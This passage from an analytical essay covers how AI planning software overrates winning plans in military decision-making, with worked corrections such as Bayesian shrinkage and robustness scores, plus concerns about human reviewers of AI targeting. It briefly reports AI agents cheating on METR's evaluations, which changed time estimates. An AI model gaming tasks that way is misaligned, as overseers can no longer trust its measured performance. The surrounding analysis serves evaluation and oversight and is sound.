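Developers could also correct the score for selection. In the example with equal errors, this means dividing every score by two, which gives an honest figure but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some scores are less certain than others. Suppose that true values have a standard deviation of 1. Plan A scores 4 with an error of 1, and plan B scores 5 with an error of 2. The corrected value is

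score × (spread of true values)² ÷ [(spread of true values)² + (error)²]

which gives 2 for A and 1 for B, so A is the better choice.

Smith and Winkler recommended a correction of this type, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. Ben-Haim asks where those prior probabilities would come from. Mudd (2026) reports in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a new version of the method beat existing ones in real evaluations at Meta, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. But a company that runs many experiments can learn how large its errors usually are, while a general staff has too few wars to do so. The correction also penalises uncertain plans, so it would again favour bombing the runway over freezing bank accounts.

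Ben-Haim's alternative does without prior probabilities. The commander sets the lowest value he will accept, and the software looks for the plan that could absorb the largest error and still reach it:

robustness = (score − lowest acceptable value) ÷ size of typical error

If the commander needs at least 1, plan A has a robustness of 3 and plan B has 2, so he should prefer A. If he needs 3.5, A's robustness falls to 0.5 and B's to 0.75, so B is the better gamble. This method has the advantage of making him state what he needs, but somebody still has to estimate the errors.

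Kwa and colleagues point out that capping scores prevents the worst effects of heavy tails. In the simulator fault example, a cap of 4 would leave the faulty plan tied with about two sound ones, so the staff would have a reason to look at all three.

A range alongside the score would at least show the commander how uncertain the score is, if it included the right uncertainties. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours allowed for chance in the results but was calculated by counting cheating as failure. The other two rules for scoring cheating gave estimates of 71 hours and more than 270 hours, both outside the interval. A planner's range should also cover the different choices people could have made when designing the score, such as when a simulated army gives up.

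### Leaving the verdict to people

Almost everyone in this debate wants a person to make the final decision. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while 20 officers on duty at all times could spend almost half an hour on each. Headquarters could add reviewers to make the checks more careful, but would lose some of the savings that made the software attractive.

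Reviewers need more than extra time if they see only the plans the software has selected. Each of those plans has already outscored hundreds of others, so any plan that exploits a fault will look excellent. Sookermany and Slensvik argue that putting a human in the loop does not solve the problem by itself, because the system also shapes what that person notices. Pfaff wants systems that make their uncertainty visible and preserve human judgement, but he warns that people who trust an output because it matches their experience may only be reinforcing their own biases.

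A staff could reduce this problem by showing reviewers some lower-scoring plans and hiding the scores at first. Reviewers who write down what they expect each plan to achieve before seeing its score give the staff something close to a second measure. Their forecasts may be no more accurate than the software's, but their mistakes will probably be different, at least until they have worked with the software long enough for its results to shape their judgement.
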